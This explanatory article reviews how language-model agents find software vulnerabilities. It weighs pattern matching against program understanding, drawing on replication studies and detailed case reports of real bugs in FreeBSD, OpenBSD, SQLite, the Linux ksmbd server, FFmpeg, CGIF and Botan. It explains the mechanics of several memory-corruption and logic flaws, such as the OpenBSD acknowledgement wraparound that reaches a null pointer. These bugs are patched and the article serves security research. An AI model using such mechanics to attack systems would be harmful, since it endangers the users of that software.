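Soon after AISLE published its results, a reader named Chase Brower reported that GPT-OSS-20b still found a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after the fix. Fort called this a fair test and ran both versions three times on each of six models:

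| Model | Flawed function flagged | Repaired function flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| All six | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Three of the models called both versions vulnerable every time, so their perfect detection of the flaw is weak evidence that they understood it. Fort adds that the prompt probably encouraged the models to look for vulnerabilities.

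The most common argument in the false alarms was that a negative length could get past the new check. FreeBSD declares the length as a type that can't be negative, but that declaration is in a separate file, so missing context may explain part of the mistake. The argument fails even without the declaration, because C would convert a negative length to a huge positive number in this comparison, and the check would reject it. Unlike the older models that Steenhoek and colleagues tested, which often overlooked such checks, these models identified the check but described a bypass that doesn't work.

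A false-positive rate this high would make a detector useless on a whole codebase. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 20 are flawed, and a model flags all 20 along with two-thirds of the safe ones:

false alarms = 9,980 × 2/3 ≈ 6,650

precision = 20 / (20 + 6,650) ≈ 0.3%

A reviewer would have to read more than 300 reports for each real bug. The two-thirds figure comes from a single function, so it is only an illustration. A repaired function still contains nearly everything that made the original look dangerous, so ordinary functions may well cause fewer false alarms.

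*Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 35 real C and C++ projects, each with a known flaw in access control or in the protection of information. A ranking step first cut the number of functions about thirtyfold, and a model then examined the remaining functions one at a time, without context. Claude Opus 4.7 found 9 of the 35 flaws and raised an average of 2,009 false alarms per run across all the projects. GPT-5.4 found 8 and raised an average of 5,516. Precision was about 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.1% for GPT-5.4, even though a flaw counted as found if any of three runs explained it. Some of the false alarms might be real but undocumented bugs, because the researchers counted only the known flaw in each project.

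These flaws are harder to judge in isolation than a buffer overflow. For example, a function in libvirt, software for managing virtual machines, let read-only users change a timeout because it lacked a permission check (CVE-2020-10701). Every line of the function is correct, so a reader can recognise the flaw only by knowing that similar functions in libvirt have that check.

### From the function to the file

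The main objection to AISLE's test is that AISLE had already done most of the search by choosing the function. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compares this to pulling the needle out of the haystack before asking the model to find it. The OpenBSD function takes up 179 lines of a 4,461-line file, and that file is one of thousands in the system. Showing a model only one function also suggests that the function has something wrong with it.

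Semgrep gave five models the whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability, then repeated the test with only the vulnerable function. Each model had eight attempts at each version. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a test between these two. Vidoc chose the file, and the model planned how to split it into chunks. A separate agent then examined each chunk and could read the rest of the project. The FreeBSD file became 42 chunks, one of which was the vulnerable function.

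Both companies tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4:

| What the model worked on | FreeBSD: Opus 4.6 | FreeBSD: GPT-5.4 | OpenBSD: Opus 4.6 | OpenBSD: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Function alone (Semgrep) | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| File in chunks, one agent for each (Vidoc Security) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

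For Semgrep's FreeBSD runs, the table counts answers that named the right function as their main finding and explained at least part of how the overflow happens. For Semgrep's OpenBSD runs, it counts only answers that identified all three elements of the bug. Vidoc required answers to identify the same root cause, which may be an easier standard to meet.

Semgrep's conclusion that none of the models it tested found either bug without extremely revealing hints understates how well they did. Opus 4.6 named the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight whole-file attempts, though only after proposing a different bug. To get the top mark for FreeBSD, a model also had to mention the size of the largest possible overflow or the limit behind it, and that limit is defined outside the function. When given only the function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all identified the nature of the bug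 every time.

In the function-level tests on OpenBSD, the hard part was identifying the wraparound that connects the missing check to the null pointer. Most answers from four of the five models noticed the missing check and the null pointer, but only 4 of the 40 runs identified the wraparound, and one of those 4 still said the code was safe. AISLE's test had included a hint about wraparound, but DeepSeek R1 considered the possibility there and dismissed it.

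David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a more controlled version at University College London. They chose six publicly documented bugs linked to Mythos Preview and gave each model the right file, tools for reading the code and no hints. Each model had three attempts per bug. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. No model found the OpenBSD bug. (The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier it lists belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so the score may be that of a much older model.)

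Kimi K2 allows the most direct comparison with AISLE's test. It flagged the FreeBSD overflow every time Fort showed it the function. When given the file, it missed the overflow in all three attempts and reported other suspicious code nearby. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, but the result fits David and Gervais's general finding that the models settled early on a plausible candidate that wasn't the target.

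An agent could submit only one finding for each file it examined, so it had to notice the right candidate and then choose it. A campaign that kept every candidate would miss fewer bugs but produce more reports to check. Some of the other candidates may also have been real bugs. For instance, GPT-5.5 once found another of the six bugs while looking for its assigned one, which counted as a failure.

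### The model or the system

Fort had anticipated the objection about search. In his view, a good scaffold isolates the code worth reading, gives the model the context it needs and filters the answers. The capability would then lie mainly in the system, and many adequate models reading all the code could find more vulnerabilities than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

The two positions match the commercial interests of the companies involved. Anthropic sells the model, AISLE sells a system built around models, and Semgrep and Vidoc Security also sell security products.

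*System Over Model* (Fort, 2026) describes a simple scanner that AISLE then built to test the idea. A cheap model writes a short security briefing on each file, searches the file for bugs and reviews its own findings over several rounds. It can search the project's text but can't run any code. The prompts are tuned to common memory errors, so they include patterns for the model to look for.

Six models used this scanner on the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file and found the overflow in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired file, they wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18. That is far fewer than the 12 false alarms in the earlier test, although three of the six models, all versions of GPT-5.4, weren't in that test. The three models that took both tests went from 4 false alarms in 9 runs to 1 in 9. The count for the repaired file excludes any false alarms about other parts of the file.

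Fort then ran GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, over about 35,000 files of FreeBSD kernel code. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. The team examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, and several were real, including a 26-year-old memory error that they reproduced with a sanitizer. All of the team's scans and tests that weekend cost under $100. So a cheap model can find new bugs without anybody choosing the function first. Fort also scanned OpenBSD, but he doesn't report finding the 27-year-old bug that way. He expects this scanner to miss many of the more complex bugs that AISLE has found by other means.

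The security researcher clearbluejar independently tested AISLE's scanner in *System Over Model, Tested*, running it with two open models on about 50 files around the FreeBSD bug. Gemma 4 31B produced 30 findings that passed the review stage, but only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the FreeBSD bug. GPT-OSS-20b did find the bug, but the review stage dropped it because the model's votes were split.

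In repeat runs, however, Gemma found the overflow in all 17 scans of that file, and the finding survived 11 of 14 reviews with GPT-OSS-20b. In its one failure, Gemma had invented a length check that wasn't in the code. clearbluejar, who also teaches a course on building such systems, then added a stage that made the model trace each finding back to something an attacker controls. This stage cut Gemma's 30 findings to 5, and it kept the real overflow in all five runs that included it. The model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from asking it to follow the data.

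Other comparisons using the same model also support AISLE's argument. On the 35 projects that Armillotta and colleagues studied, Opus 4.7 found 5 flaws when it explored the code as an agent. It found 20 when their system gave it a list of functions to check, the code around each one and a summary of how the project handles security. Removing the surrounding code reduced this to 13, and removing the summary reduced it to 11. But the system also raised 1,732 false alarms, compared with 410 for the agent, because it examined far more functions.

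Different models get different results with the same system. With Vidoc's method, Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD bug in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 never found it. With the system from Armillotta and colleagues, GPT-5.4 found 14 flaws and Opus 4.7 found 20. The programmer antirez argues that repeated attempts can't make up for this difference, because a model eventually stops producing new ideas about a piece of code.

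The replications don't settle whether Mythos Preview was much better at discovery. Each model had only three to eight attempts at the OpenBSD bug in each setup, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how often Mythos Preview found it when working on the right file. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a clear jump in writing exploits but an uncertain one in finding vulnerabilities. It suggests that the model's advantage in discovery may largely be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which bugs matter.

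Later results from the download tool curl show that a specialised system can compete with the leading labs. According to AISLE, curl had ten pending CVEs by 28 August, six of them reported by AISLE after Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems had reported none. This is good evidence for AISLE's product, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from the system and how much from the models, since the company uses a range of models, including Anthropic's.

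### What recognition can explain

Pattern matching can plausibly explain how a model chooses where to look. Carlini and colleagues ranked files highest if they, for example, parse data from the internet or check passwords, which is often clear from names and comments. Pattern matching can also explain why a model first suspects an unchecked copy. These two steps account for most of the discovery of the FreeBSD bug, because the buffer and the copy are in the same short function.

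Matching code by its appearance doesn't explain how GPT-OSS-120b cleared the repaired function three times out of three, since that function looked almost the same as the flawed one. The Java example also requires the model to follow values through the code, unless it has memorised the answer. A model can also detect that a check is missing without identifying what the check is for. One of Vidoc's agents did this in the encryption library wolfSSL. It found an unchecked length in the right place but missed the real flaw, which was that the code accepted unsuitable types of hash for a given key.

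The discovery of the OpenBSD bug is the hardest to explain as pattern matching, because each part of the bug is harmless without the others. antirez tried weaker models on it, including GPT-OSS-120b, and says they reported the missing check and the overflow without understanding why the two together cause a crash. He calls this "pattern matching of bug classes". He says somewhat stronger models are less likely to report any bug there, because they no longer raise the false alarm but still can't find the real problem.

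That seems to conflict with the full marks AISLE gave GPT-OSS-120b, but the hint about wraparound may explain the difference. The hint supplied the link between the parts, and the model had to work out the consequence. Running the same prompt on the repaired OpenBSD function would show whether the model's answer depended on that link, but Fort reports the repaired-code test only for FreeBSD.

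## Case reports: what each discovered bug required

The FreeBSD and OpenBSD bugs are among the few zero-days whose discovery is described in some detail. These case reports lack the controls of an experiment. Their advantage over most benchmarks is that the model can't have looked up the answer.

A model can draw on remembered solutions when a bug is already known. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit published Linux vulnerabilities, it sometimes referred to walkthroughs that other people had written. This is a large part of why they now test on zero-days. They argue that a model can't have found a bug by remembering its training data if nobody knew about the bug.

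A model can have learned a type of bug even if it has never seen the particular bug it finds. A model that finds an unknown buffer overflow has read about many known ones. Programmers also copy code between projects, so the fix for one project's zero-day may have been public in another project for years.

It is also hard to be sure that each bug was unknown when the model found it. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, noticed that several bugs in Anthropic's public list of findings seem to have been patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. The model may not have read any of these fixes, since they may be newer than its training data.

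The bugs below all belong to fairly familiar types, but they differ in how much the model still had to work out once it had the type in mind.

### SQLite: starting from a recent fix

Glazunov and Brand tested a system called Naptime on CyberSecEval 2. They designed it mainly for variant analysis, the search for further instances of a known bug. An agent in Naptime can claim success only through a reporting tool, which triggers an automatic check, typically for a crash. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would weigh several hypotheses within one run, but this was very inefficient. Naptime instead starts many independent runs, and the model pursues one hypothesis in each. Hypothesis-and-test search is therefore part of the scaffold, whether or not the model would have searched this way by itself.

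Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. In October 2024 its agent, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and Google Project Zero (2024) published excerpts from the run. For each nontrivial recent change to SQLite's code, the team gave the agent the developers' description and the altered lines, and asked it to look for related problems that might not have been fixed. They considered this easier for a model than an open-ended search, because it starts from a concrete theory that a similar bug is probably nearby. The programmer Willison (2024), in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, attributed the success to pattern matching against the old bug.

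SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0 and uses −1 as a marker for the row's built-in identifier. The flawed function subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as an array index. For the row identifier, the index is −2, so the function writes to memory before the start of the array.

The change the agent received concerned conditions in database queries, and the agent first guessed that SQLite might handle some of them wrongly. It adapted a test from the change, but the test needed a component missing from this build, so the agent wrote a new query that used a built-in feature called `generate_series` instead. The query crashed SQLite in a function the agent hadn't set out to examine. Project Zero describes the agent's hypothesis up to that point as quite vague, and the bug as only loosely related to the original change.

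After the crash, the agent traced the −1 through the subtraction, explained the flaw clearly and wrote a query aimed at exactly that case.

Willison's explanation covers how the agent got to the right part of the code, but not how it found the bug, because the bug wasn't really a variant of the one it started from. Much of the bug-finding depended on running the program. SQLite's developers had already written an assertion, a line that stops a test build when the position is out of range, and the team had given the agent a build with assertions switched on. The agent had to reach that line with an unusual query, but could do so without first noticing that the function mishandled −1.

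The model didn't find the bug by blind trial and error either. The team ran a fuzzer for 150 CPU-hours, with the necessary keywords among its starting inputs, and it didn't find the bug. The model knew SQLite well enough to choose `generate_series`, often without looking anything up. This knowledge also came from training, but it was about the program, not the flaw. Project Zero noted that the usual fuzzing setups had never covered the current version of this function, and thought that a fuzzer written for a specific target would probably do at least as well as the agent.

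### A Linux file server: reading without running

In the next well-documented case, the model used no tools. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes a test of whether OpenAI's o3 could find a bug that Heelan had already found by hand. He prompted o3 with code from ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol.

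Both that bug and the one o3 later discovered are use-after-free errors, in which a program releases a block of memory and then keeps using it, although the memory may now contain something else. In the known bug, the server releases a user's record during a repeated login, and later code can use the record without replacing it first. Heelan estimates that he could explain the bug to a colleague in ten minutes.

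The smaller version of the test had about 3,300 lines of code: the login code, the functions it calls up to three calls deep, and the code that receives requests. The larger version had the code for every type of request. The prompt contained an explanation of how the server works and instructions to look for use-after-free errors and to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm.

| Model | Lines of code supplied | Runs that found the known bug |
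|---|---|---|
| o3 | About 3,300 | 8 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About 3,300 | 3 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | About 3,300 | 0 of 100 |
| o3 | About 12,000 | 1 of 100 |

In the smaller version, o3 reported no bug in 66 runs and a wrong one in 28. (With the 8 successes this makes 102, so one of the figures is slightly off.) Chance could easily explain o3's lead over Sonnet 3.7, but it is less likely to explain o3's fall from 8 successes to 1 in the larger version. Both versions included the relevant code, but the larger one gave o3 more places to look, which also hurt the models that Semgrep tested on whole files.

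Among the reports from the larger version, Heelan came across one describing a bug he hadn't known about. This is the code, shortened, with a comment added:

```c
ksmbd_conn_wait_idle(conn);    /* waits for this connection only */
if (sess->user) {
    ksmbd_free_user(sess->user);
    sess->user = NULL;
}
```

The vulnerable code runs when a user logs off. The server waits for unfinished requests, releases the user's record and clears the pointer to it. But SMB lets two connections share one session. If the first connection logs off while the second is still writing a file, the server waits only for the first connection's requests, and the second may then read a record that no longer exists. The server counts the requests using the session but not those using the user's record.

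Clearing a pointer after releasing the memory is the standard precaution against use-after-free, so this code looks safe. Heelan had proposed the same line as the fix for the bug he found by hand. He realised from o3's report that it wasn't enough, because another connection could use the record in the short time before the server clears the pointer. He then found that some of o3's earlier reports contained the same mistake, while others pointed out the problem.

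This case is good evidence that o3 understood the program. No single line is wrong, o3 couldn't run anything, and seeing the flaw requires picturing two requests in progress at once. A lucky guess wouldn't have included the shared session, the uncounted record and the incomplete wait.

But o3 had help from Heelan, who chose the server, selected the code and named the type of bug. He also had to recognise the useful reports, and he estimates that there was only about one for every 50 that weren't useful. The whole process was a hypothesis-and-test search in which the model supplied the hypotheses and a person tested them.

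### Three routes taken by Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, agents could do more of the checking themselves. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.6 in a virtual machine with ordinary utilities, debuggers, fuzzers and the source code of open-source projects, but gave it no special instructions for using the tools. They described three of the bugs, each of which it found in a different way.

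The first bug was in Ghostscript, which processes PostScript and PDF files. Claude tried fuzzing it and then reading the code, but neither turned up anything significant. It then read the project's change history and found a change that dealt with a security problem, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a missing bounds check. Claude worked out what the developers had changed, looked for other places that called the same function, and found one they had left unprotected. It then built a file that crashed the program.

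This is variant analysis, as in the SQLite case, but here Claude chose the starting point itself and the new bug closely resembled the old one. Claude got the pattern from the old fix but still had to check whether the same danger existed at the other call.

Claude's work on OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, began with the same two failures. Claude then searched the code for functions that often cause trouble, such as `strcat`, which adds one piece of text to the end of another without checking that there is room. One part of the program called `strcat` several times in a row, and the combined text could outgrow its buffer. Fuzzers had rarely reached this line because many conditions must hold before the program runs it.

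A text search for `strcat` is about the simplest pattern matching there is, and most of the calls it finds are usually harmless. The search led Claude to this call, but deciding that it was dangerous required a modest amount of program understanding. Claude had to work out how long the text could get, as with the copy in `greet`.

In the third project, the image library CGIF, Carlini and colleagues were more surprised by how Claude proved the flaw than by how it found it. CGIF was written on the assumption that compressing an image always makes it smaller. GIF files use a compression method called LZW, which builds a table of sequences that have already appeared and replaces each repeat with a short code. In an image with 256 colours, each pixel takes eight bits and even the shortest code takes nine, so the method saves space only when a code stands for more than one pixel.

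When its fixed-size table is full, the compressor writes a "clear" code and starts again with a nearly empty table. An image with few repeats can therefore be larger after compression than before, and CGIF would then write past the end of its buffer.

Claude may have suspected the overflow because it recognized a common mistake, a program underestimating the size of its output. But to build a file that triggers the overflow, Claude had to know how LZW behaves when its table fills up. Carlini and colleagues point out that a fuzzer could run every line and every branch of CGIF without triggering the bug, because it takes a very specific sequence of operations.

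A 20 February post on Openwall's security mailing list supports the existence of these bugs by tracing all three to fixes in the projects' code (Openwall, 2026). None had a CVE at that point, and only the CGIF fix had been included in a release.

### OpenBSD: a condition that looks impossible

The OpenBSD bug that Mythos Preview found is easiest to follow with small numbers.

Computers that communicate over TCP number the bytes they send so that the receiver can acknowledge them. A basic acknowledgement covers only an unbroken run of bytes. If bytes 1–10 and 15–20 arrive, the receiver can confirm only the first ten, and the sender has to resend everything after them. Selective acknowledgement, which OpenBSD added in 1998, lets the receiver confirm 15–20 as well. The sender keeps a list of the gaps, which here has one entry, 11–14.

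Each selective acknowledgement gives the start and end of a range of bytes. When one arrives, OpenBSD does this:

1. It checks that the end isn't beyond the last byte it sent. It doesn't check the start.
2. It goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any gaps that the range covers.
3. If the range starts after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which is 20, there must be a new gap in between. OpenBSD attaches this gap to the last one in the list.

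If step 2 deletes the only gap and step 3 then tries to add a new one, step 3 has nothing to attach it to, so the kernel writes through a null pointer (one that points nowhere) and crashes. But it seems that one range can't trigger both steps, because it must start at 11 or earlier to delete the whole gap and at 21 or later to add a new one.

The bug depends on how OpenBSD decides which of two sequence numbers is earlier. Sequence numbers have 32 bits and wrap around to 0 after the largest value, so they form a ring. To decide whether *a* comes before *b*, OpenBSD calculates *a* − *b*, stores the result as a signed 32-bit number and checks whether it is negative. This works if the two numbers are less than half the ring apart, as genuine ones always are.

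On a smaller ring of 256 numbers, the arithmetic is easy to follow. Signed 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127, so a result of 128 or more wraps around and becomes negative. Now suppose that a range claims to start at 146 and end at 14:

- 146 − 11 = 135, which wraps to 135 − 256 = −121. The result is negative, so 146 counts as *before* 11, and OpenBSD deletes the gap.
- 20 − 146 = −126. This is negative too, so 146 counts as *after* 20, and OpenBSD tries to add a new gap.

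On the ring, 146 is 121 steps behind 11 and 126 steps ahead of 20. Both distances are less than half of 256, so under the rule 146 comes both before 11 and after 20. For this to happen on the real ring, the start has to be about 2³¹, or 2.1 billion, away from the bytes in use. The code accepts such a number because it lacks a check on the start.

That omission has no effect by itself, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 does the same thing as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10. The code seems unable to reach the null pointer, and the comparison is correct for every number that should occur.

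The official patch from OpenBSD (2026), dated 25 March, adds two conditions. The first skips any range that starts before the oldest unacknowledged byte, so it would reject 146 in the example. The second checks that a last gap exists before attaching a new one to it. Just below that line, an old comment describes the last gap and adds "(and it's not NULL)", which shows that the developers had considered the danger and ruled it out, for a reason that holds for ordinary numbers.

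Finding this crash requires doubting the comment and looking for a number that satisfies both conditions. Pattern matching could flag each part of the bug separately, since ranges with only one end checked, possible null pointers and wrapping arithmetic are all well-known hazards, but the weaker models in the previous section showed that flagging the parts isn't enough.

Random testing would hardly ever have found a start that passes both comparisons. In the example, 10 of the 256 possible starts do (139 to 148). With the same gap on the real ring, only 10 out of 4.3 billion would. More unacknowledged data widens that range, but a guess still has little chance of landing in it unless someone has worked out which values to try.

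So finding the bug required understanding the program, whatever first pointed the agent to it. Carlini and colleagues don't say whether the agent derived the whole chain before running anything or found part of it in a debugger. They report that the successful run cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand, and nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed.

### A collision in FFmpeg and an oversight in FreeBSD

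Another bug involving marker values was in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. The H.264 video format divides each frame into slices, and the slices into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from the neighbouring block, but only if both belong to the same slice. It keeps a table that records which slice each position belongs to.

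Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold numbers from 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535, which means that the position doesn't belong to any slice yet. But the slice counter has 32 bits, and FFmpeg sets no upper limit on it. If a frame has 65,536 slices, the last of them is number 65,535. When FFmpeg processes a block of that slice at the edge of the frame, the neighbouring entry still contains 65,535, so FFmpeg treats the neighbour as part of the same slice. The neighbour doesn't exist, so FFmpeg writes outside its allocated memory.

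The marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned the mistake into a vulnerability. Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, far below the limit. The comparison presumably runs on those videos too, so a fuzzer guided by line coverage would have no indication that the code needed more testing.

FFmpeg treats an ordinary number as a marker, which is almost the reverse of the SQLite bug. A model with the fairly abstract habit of checking whether a real value can equal a marker could suspect both bugs. To find the FFmpeg bug, it would then have to compare the counter's size with that of the table entries and work out what happens at the edge of the frame. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the bug critical, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes, and they expect it would be hard to exploit.

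The FreeBSD overflow is much easier to see. The function checks the length of the data it copies against a general limit of 400 bytes, but the buffer has only 96 bytes left, so it can write up to 304 bytes too many. A reader can find the flaw by comparing the two numbers, as the small models in Fort's test did.

Yet the bug survived for 17 years, and the agents found it after scanning hundreds of files over several hours. Carlini and colleagues conclude that scale helps, because a model can read every important file, including those that people skip on the assumption that someone has already checked them. Old bugs aren't necessarily subtle. Pattern matching and a subtraction would have been enough to find this one if a person or program had looked at the right function.

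Carlini and colleagues also used Mythos Preview on programs distributed without source code, where it couldn't rely on comments or on the names the developers had used in the code. The model reconstructed plausible source code, searched it for flaws and checked them against the actual program. They report finding vulnerabilities in browsers and operating systems with this method. That would suggest the model doesn't depend on matching familiar names, though it may have made the code look more familiar when it reconstructed it. None of these bugs had a patch in April, so there were no details to examine.

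### Logic bugs

Every flaw described so far makes a program use memory that it shouldn't, which a crash or a sanitizer can usually reveal. Both of Anthropic's teams concentrated on such bugs partly for that reason. In a logic bug, the program runs without crashing but does something it is meant to prevent, such as letting a stranger log in. A fuzzer then has no crash or sanitizer error to detect, and finding the bug requires knowing what the code is supposed to do.

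Botan, a cryptography library, had a vulnerability in the code that checks certificates. A certificate links a name to a cryptographic key, and a program keeps a store of certificates that it trusts. OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a Botan function that returned "true" if any certificate in the store had the same name as a given certificate and, if there was one, the same key identifier. The function's name suggested that it looked for the certificate itself, and version 3.11.0 added code that relied on it to do so. An impostor's certificate with the right name could therefore pass as a trusted one.

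Looking up certificates by name is reasonable on its own, and the new code would have been correct if the function had done what its name implied. Finding the flaw requires reading what the function does instead of trusting its name, and knowing that two different certificates can share a name.

The Botan bug caused no crash, so the researcher who reported it had to confirm it another way. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*, he says that a language model found the bug and that he then validated it himself. He made a certificate that Botan accepted but OpenSSL, another library that does the same job, rejected. A comparison like this can replace the sanitizer, but only where a second program exists and is correct.

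Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it does. For example, it can identify that a login function should admit only authorised users, even if the code contains a way around that. When they wrote this, almost none of the logic bugs they had found with it had been patched, so readers could not verify the claim themselves.

Anthropic (2026) lists about 95 CVE records from its programme as of 2 November. Around 70 are memory errors, and 14 concern logins, permissions, certificates, signatures or encryption. So the models find logic bugs in real software, but the proportions are weak evidence of how good they are at it, because Anthropic chose the targets and favoured bugs it could easily confirm.

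Identifying what code is for may involve pattern matching. A model's training data describes many login functions, all of them meant to keep out unauthorized users. The model can check new login code against that purpose, but it still has to work through the code to determine whether it keeps those users out.

### The cases side by side

This table lists the bugs roughly in order of the minimum reasoning needed to find them, from least to most. The models may have done more reasoning than that, or found the bugs another way.

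| Bug | What could arouse suspicion | What remained to work out | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | A copy of data from the network | Up to 400 bytes go into a space of 96 | Pattern matching, with simple arithmetic |
| OpenSC | Repeated calls to `strcat` | How long the combined text can get | Pattern matching, then some program understanding |
| Ghostscript | An earlier security fix | Whether another call has the same problem | Pattern matching, then some program understanding |
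| SQLite | A recent change to related code | Little before the crash, the cause after it | Hypothesis-and-test search |
| FFmpeg | A marker that looks like a number | Whether a real slice can have that number | Program understanding |
| CGIF | An assumption about the size of the output | When LZW makes data longer | Program understanding, used to build a test |
| Linux file server | The type of bug named in the prompt | How two connections share one record | Program understanding |
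| Botan | A check that trusts another function | What the function really compares | Program understanding, including the code's purpose |
| OpenBSD | A missing check on one end of a range | A number that satisfies two opposite conditions | Program understanding |

The order of the last few rows is debatable. For someone who works with certificates every day, the Botan bug might be easier than the FFmpeg bug.

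### What the accounts leave out

Five of the nine rows describe bugs that mainly required program understanding, but that proportion can't be generalized to all machine-discovered bugs. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues chose their three examples to show what language models can do that other tools can't, and the April post describes its main examples as particularly interesting. Ordinary bugs are less interesting to write about, so they are probably much more common among the findings than in the write-ups.

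These examples come from a large pool. By 2 November, Anthropic had counted 37,966 candidates, which its *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or hypothesis before any sorting. In April, fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found by then had been fully patched, and the team withheld details of the rest. The choice of cases therefore also depended on which developers fixed their code quickly.

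These accounts seldom report failed runs. Heelan is the exception, and he reports that the model that explained how two connections could share a record also missed a simpler bug in 92 of 100 attempts. There is no breakdown of the thousand OpenBSD runs. Other agents may have read the same function and dismissed the problem, or noticed the missing check and gone no further. Either would be useful to know, because a model that finds the whole chain in half its runs is doing something different from one that finds it by chance once in several hundred.

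Google and Anthropic were also describing their own systems. Outsiders can verify that the bugs were real, since the patches are public and in some cases the developers' comments show what they had overlooked. But outsiders can't verify in the same way how the models found them, because Big Sleep's published excerpts are highlights the team selected, and the accounts of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are mostly summaries by the researchers.

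The models' bug reports aren't a reliable record of how they found the bugs. Heelan noticed that o3's reports read like a human expert's, condensed to the findings, while Sonnet 3.7's were closer to a work log. The condensed version is easier to follow, but it leaves out the wrong turns. Big Sleep's final report on SQLite correctly explains that −1 becomes −2 and breaks the assertion. Excerpts from the run show that the crash came before the agent spotted the unhandled −1, but someone who had only the report would assume that the agent had spotted it first and written a query to test it.

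## Records of how agents search: hypotheses, tests and abandoned leads

Case reports mostly describe runs that succeeded. But an agent leaves a log, called a trajectory, of the files it opened, the commands it ran and the reasoning it wrote. With enough trajectories, researchers can count how many guesses the agents made, how many they checked and how many they dropped.

### The loop

The scaffold that Carlini and colleagues used with Mythos Preview shows how these agents typically work. Suppose its target is the server that contains `greet`, the function with the 16-byte buffer:

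1. The model ranks the server's files. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and the file with the message parser gets a 5.
2. A separate agent starts on each file, which makes the agents less likely to find the same bug hundreds of times.
3. The agent reads the code and suspects a flaw, such as a long name overflowing the buffer.
4. It runs the server to test the guess. If the result is unclear, it can add logging code or use a debugger.
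5. If the server crashes, the agent writes a report that includes the input responsible. If the parser cuts the name short, the agent drops the guess and tries another, or reports that it found no bug.
6. A final agent reviews the report and removes bugs that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

The scaffold imposes only the ranking, the division into files and the final review. The prompt prescribes no method, so the model largely decides how to guess and test between those steps. In Naptime, by contrast, the scaffold limited each run to a single hypothesis.

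Some mistakes remain after all these steps. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, people reviewed 1,900 of the model's findings and confirmed 1,726 (90.8%). The 1,900 probably weren't a random sample, so the rate could be lower among the other 21,000.

### How 300 runs spent their time

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, analysed 300 trajectories of Qwen3.8-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, as it looked for vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The agents formed 9,551 hypotheses, about 32 per run:

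| What happened to the hypothesis | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never started checking it | 2,250 | 23.6% |
| The agent started checking it but gave up without a conclusion | 4,576 | 47.9% |
| The agent reached a conclusion | 2,725 | 28.5% |

The agents therefore started checking 7,301 hypotheses and abandoned 62.7% of those checks. The last row includes both confirmed and rejected hypotheses.

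Checking hypotheses took 73.8% of the running time, and forming them took 7.3%. On average, checking a hypothesis took 11.1 times as long as forming one.

Zhang and colleagues got these figures by having another agent, running the same model, label each step as forming a hypothesis, checking one, or neither. Steps that could have been either forming or checking counted as checking, so 73.8% is an upper bound for checking, 7.3% is a lower bound for forming, and the ratio of 11.1 is probably too high. These bounds account for ambiguous steps but not for labelling mistakes.

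Zhang and colleagues describe the hypotheses as starting from local evidence, such as a dangerous operation or a missing check. Pattern matching could supply many of those. But their "verification" includes both following data from one function to another, which uses program understanding, and testing the program by running it. For example, an agent could read the callers of `greet` to see whether they limit the name, or send the server a long name. The figures don't separate the time spent on each kind of verification.

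Even so, the agents spent most of their time on work that a detector never does, because a detector gives its result at the first sign of a vulnerability.

The number of abandoned checks is harder to interpret, because dropping a weak lead early can be sensible when time is short. But the Qwen agent abandoned nearly half of its hypotheses before establishing whether they were right, while the reverse engineer in the study by Votipka and colleagues gave up his idea only after showing that it was wrong.

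### An experiment with false leads
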